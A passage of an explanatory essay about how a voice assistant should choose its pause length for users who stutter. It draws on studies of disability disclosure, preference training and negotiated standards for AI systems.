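The company could let users change a setting, ask them a question when they first use the assistant, or have the assistant infer what they need from how they speak. It could also let users mark the end of a request themselves. Lea and colleagues describe phones where the user holds a button while speaking, and dictation software that stops when the user presses a button.

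| Method | Effort for the user | What the company learns | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Has to find it and change it | That this person wants a longer wait | People who never find it keep the default |
| Question at the start | One answer, updated if needs change | A need or a diagnosis, depending on the wording | The answer goes out of date, or the user guesses wrong |
| Inference from speech | None | Possibly a disability the user never mentioned | Misses stuttering that sounds fluent, mistakes thinking for a block |
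| Button held while speaking | Some effort with every request | Nothing about the user's speech | Few, but some people cannot hold a button |

An assistant might not need to classify its users if it could judge each pause correctly. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) tested this on Turkish speech. An agent with a fixed wait had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt at only 10% of the pauses within turns. Adding a model that judged from the words whether the speaker had finished shortened the wait by only about 0.1 seconds.

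In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) played pauses from casual conversations to several commercial and research voice systems. One of them, OpenAI's GPT Realtime, lets developers choose how much silence ends a turn, with a documented default of half a second. At that setting it spoke during 17% of the pauses, compared with 26% at 0.3 seconds. OpenAI also offers a mode that uses meaning to detect the end of a turn. On a smaller set of the same pauses, the version of this mode that waits longest spoke during only 6%. But it usually still replied to the unfinished turn, starting a median of 6 seconds after the person had resumed. So a user who asks for more patience might only get slower replies. Bastani and Modarressi selected lively conversations, so these rates may not apply to ordinary speech and are even less likely to apply to stuttered speech.

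### The cost of saying why

Asking users about a disability can change more of a system's behaviour than the users want. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 answers from six language models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. Only some versions of each question mentioned that the user was autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism, and 15.5% when they did not. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely.

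The researchers also tested particular traits, such as being introverted. The models' answers often changed differently for the diagnosis than for the trait stereotypically associated with it. This is a reason for the company to ask "Would you like more time to finish speaking?" rather than "Do you stutter?", because the first question identifies the need directly, while a diagnosis may also affect the assistant's answers about jobs or dating. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave better, but a company that personalises by diagnosis should test for this effect.

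Giving different users different advice is not always harmful. Wohn and colleagues showed 11 autistic adults examples of advice from AI models. One participant was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, but another appreciated cautious advice because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout." Most said they would still tell a model that they were autistic if they wanted personal advice. Some preferred to describe their traits or needs instead, and one suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers.

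Wohn and colleagues apply five principles of consent to personalisation: it should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and undemanding. The last two conflict because detailed instructions take effort. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini let users write a profile and can also personalise responses based on past chats. Using past chats takes users less effort but gives them less control. A voice assistant's inferences are especially hard to make voluntary, because users cannot speak to it without revealing how they speak.

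Even a neutral setting can reveal a disability. If nearly everyone who chooses "Long" stutters, anyone who sees that setting can guess that the user stutters. The setting would reveal less if the company also offered it to people who like to think before they finish a sentence or who are speaking a second language.

### Choosing the default

The company still has to choose a default for people who never change the setting. Suppose a share s of the people who need more time switch to Long, and fluent users change nothing. The average is then 73 + 6s with Short as the default and 74.4 + s with Medium, so Short has the higher average once s exceeds 28%.

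When more people use the setting, those who don't find it can therefore end up worse off. As more of the smaller group switch to Long, fluent users make up a larger share of those left on the default, and the average rule moves towards Short. If 30% switch, Short gives an average of 74.8 and Medium 74.7. But with Short, the other 70% of the smaller group stay at 10, whereas with Medium they would have 60. Some of them may be unable to switch because the assistant cuts them off when they ask it to change the setting.

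An engineer behind the veil of ignorance therefore has to consider both whether she will need a longer wait and whether she will manage to get one. A floor of 50 for every user would still rule out Short as the default.

People who describe what they want from AI often distinguish between how it should behave by default and how it should behave on request. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the only theme that came up in nearly half of the answers (49%). Some people took this to mean facts with sources, some took it to mean expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. About 12% asked for behaviour that adapts to the user or the situation, and about 1% explicitly rejected personalisation.

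Some wishes were conditional, such as one person's that an assistant "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Suppose she compares a plain reply with a chatty one during preference training and picks the plain one. The data would record her choice, but not that she would accept a chatty reply when a user asks for one. Developers could find this out by also having her compare replies to a user who asks for a chatty style. But they would have to know which conditions to test, and they might learn that only from open-ended answers like hers.

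The percentages show what came to participants' minds, not how many of them would accept each behaviour. The answers averaged 40 words, the question invited people to mention different contexts, and all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

A system that learns from what people choose, instead of what they say they want, could drift away from the truthfulness that so many people asked for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 responses containing factual claims. Nine of those responses had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the response with the most mistakes.

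### Conflicts that remain

Personalisation works best when one user's choice hardly affects anyone else. Whether an AI system should sound human is a good example. Of the people who mentioned it in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, 57% wanted it, 33% did not and the rest had mixed feelings. Each person can have the style they prefer without changing anyone else's conversation.

Only some safety restrictions can sensibly vary between users. One participant complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Relaxing the restriction for that person would probably harm nobody. Another participant wrote, "Don't help terrorists", and a company can't sensibly treat that as a personal preference that other users may switch off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant must respond to the competing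 claims of its user, its developer and society. It proposes that the principles for doing so should come from fair deliberation in society, which includes laws and norms as well as ethical standards.

Some systems cannot behave differently for different people at the same time. A car carrying four passengers has one speed, which also affects pedestrians and other drivers who never chose the car's settings. The problem is milder for a smart speaker in a shared kitchen. It could recognise each voice and adjust how long it waits before responding, but everyone at the table has to listen to the exchange, and if it misidentifies a voice, that person gets the wrong setting.

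A benefits office can adapt a little more. It could let each claimant choose between an AI decision and a public servant, since claimants differ in how much accuracy they would give up for speed. But everyone who chooses a public servant joins the same queue, which makes others in it wait longer. The office must also apply the same eligibility rules to everyone, so claimants cannot choose more generous ones.

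### Negotiating standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate standards for AI systems instead of combining everyone's preferences. These standards would depend on each system's role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. Within those standards, a system would still learn what its user wants, but satisfying that user would no longer be its only aim.

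Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference training already works partly in this way. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the raters are judging it against a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their comparisons are evidence about that standard, and the majority can be wrong about it. For instance, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, counting all votes equally will produce a harmful system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to the people most exposed to the harm, or even give some people a veto.

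They also describe a good assistant. It would not assume that it knows what its user wants, or that a preference in one situation holds in another. When a choice is hard, it would help the user decide without pretending to know the best answer. It would also respect other people, and might refuse to help its user harm them.

In the company's case, one standard might be that a voice assistant should let people finish speaking. Many fluent users could accept this as part of what listening means, even if they would choose Short for themselves. The standard would not determine how many seconds to wait, so the groups would still have to negotiate something more exact, such as a limit on how often the assistant may interrupt anyone.

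Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also think disagreement often matters less than it seems, because where a system barely affects outsiders, each party can use its own system. This assumes that somebody will build a system for each party, which may not happen for a group that makes up 1% of users.

A more basic objection is that the result of a negotiation depends on who takes part and what happens if they fail to agree. Every change of setting in the worked case makes one group worse off. If the company keeps Short until the groups agree on something else, fluent users can refuse to agree.

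Suppose instead that nobody gets an assistant until the two groups agree, and that having none is worth 0 to both. Mathematician John Nash's bargaining formula picks the option with the highest product of the two groups' gains. The products are 80 × 10 = 800 for Short, 76 × 60 = 4,560 for Medium and 65 × 70 = 4,550 for Long, so Medium narrowly wins. But if fluent users can switch to a rival assistant worth 77 to them, they will refuse both Medium and Long. The other group has no alternative, so it does better accepting Short, which is worth 10 to it, than getting nothing. The outcome changes from Medium to Short because fluent users can now leave, even though neither group's preferences about the three settings have changed.

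Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement needs fair conditions. These might require that everyone gain relative to a fair starting position, or that nobody could reasonably reject the standard. They favour the second, which means justifying a standard to each stakeholder, but do not examine the question in detail. They also suggest that, where people have not agreed, systems could follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Whoever has to work out those standards is in much the same position as the engineer behind the veil.

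Later work develops both ideas. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems with limited resources approximate an ideal negotiation between rational people with perfect information and unlimited time. More information and time would prevent hasty or ignorant agreements, but fluent users would still have bargaining power because they would know they could leave. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents could judge a proposed agreement by whether it is justifiable to each party, as well as by self-interest. This test addresses bargaining power more directly, because being able to leave does not justify interrupting someone. But the designers of those agents would have a lot of influence over what counts as a justification.

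Taking part can also be harder for some people. Tang and colleagues note that people who stutter may feel less comfortable stuttering openly in front of people who have never stuttered. If the company negotiates its standard in a fast-moving meeting, the people who most need a longer pause may be unable to finish arguing for one. Written submissions and longer speaking turns would help, but the company would have to arrange them before the negotiation.
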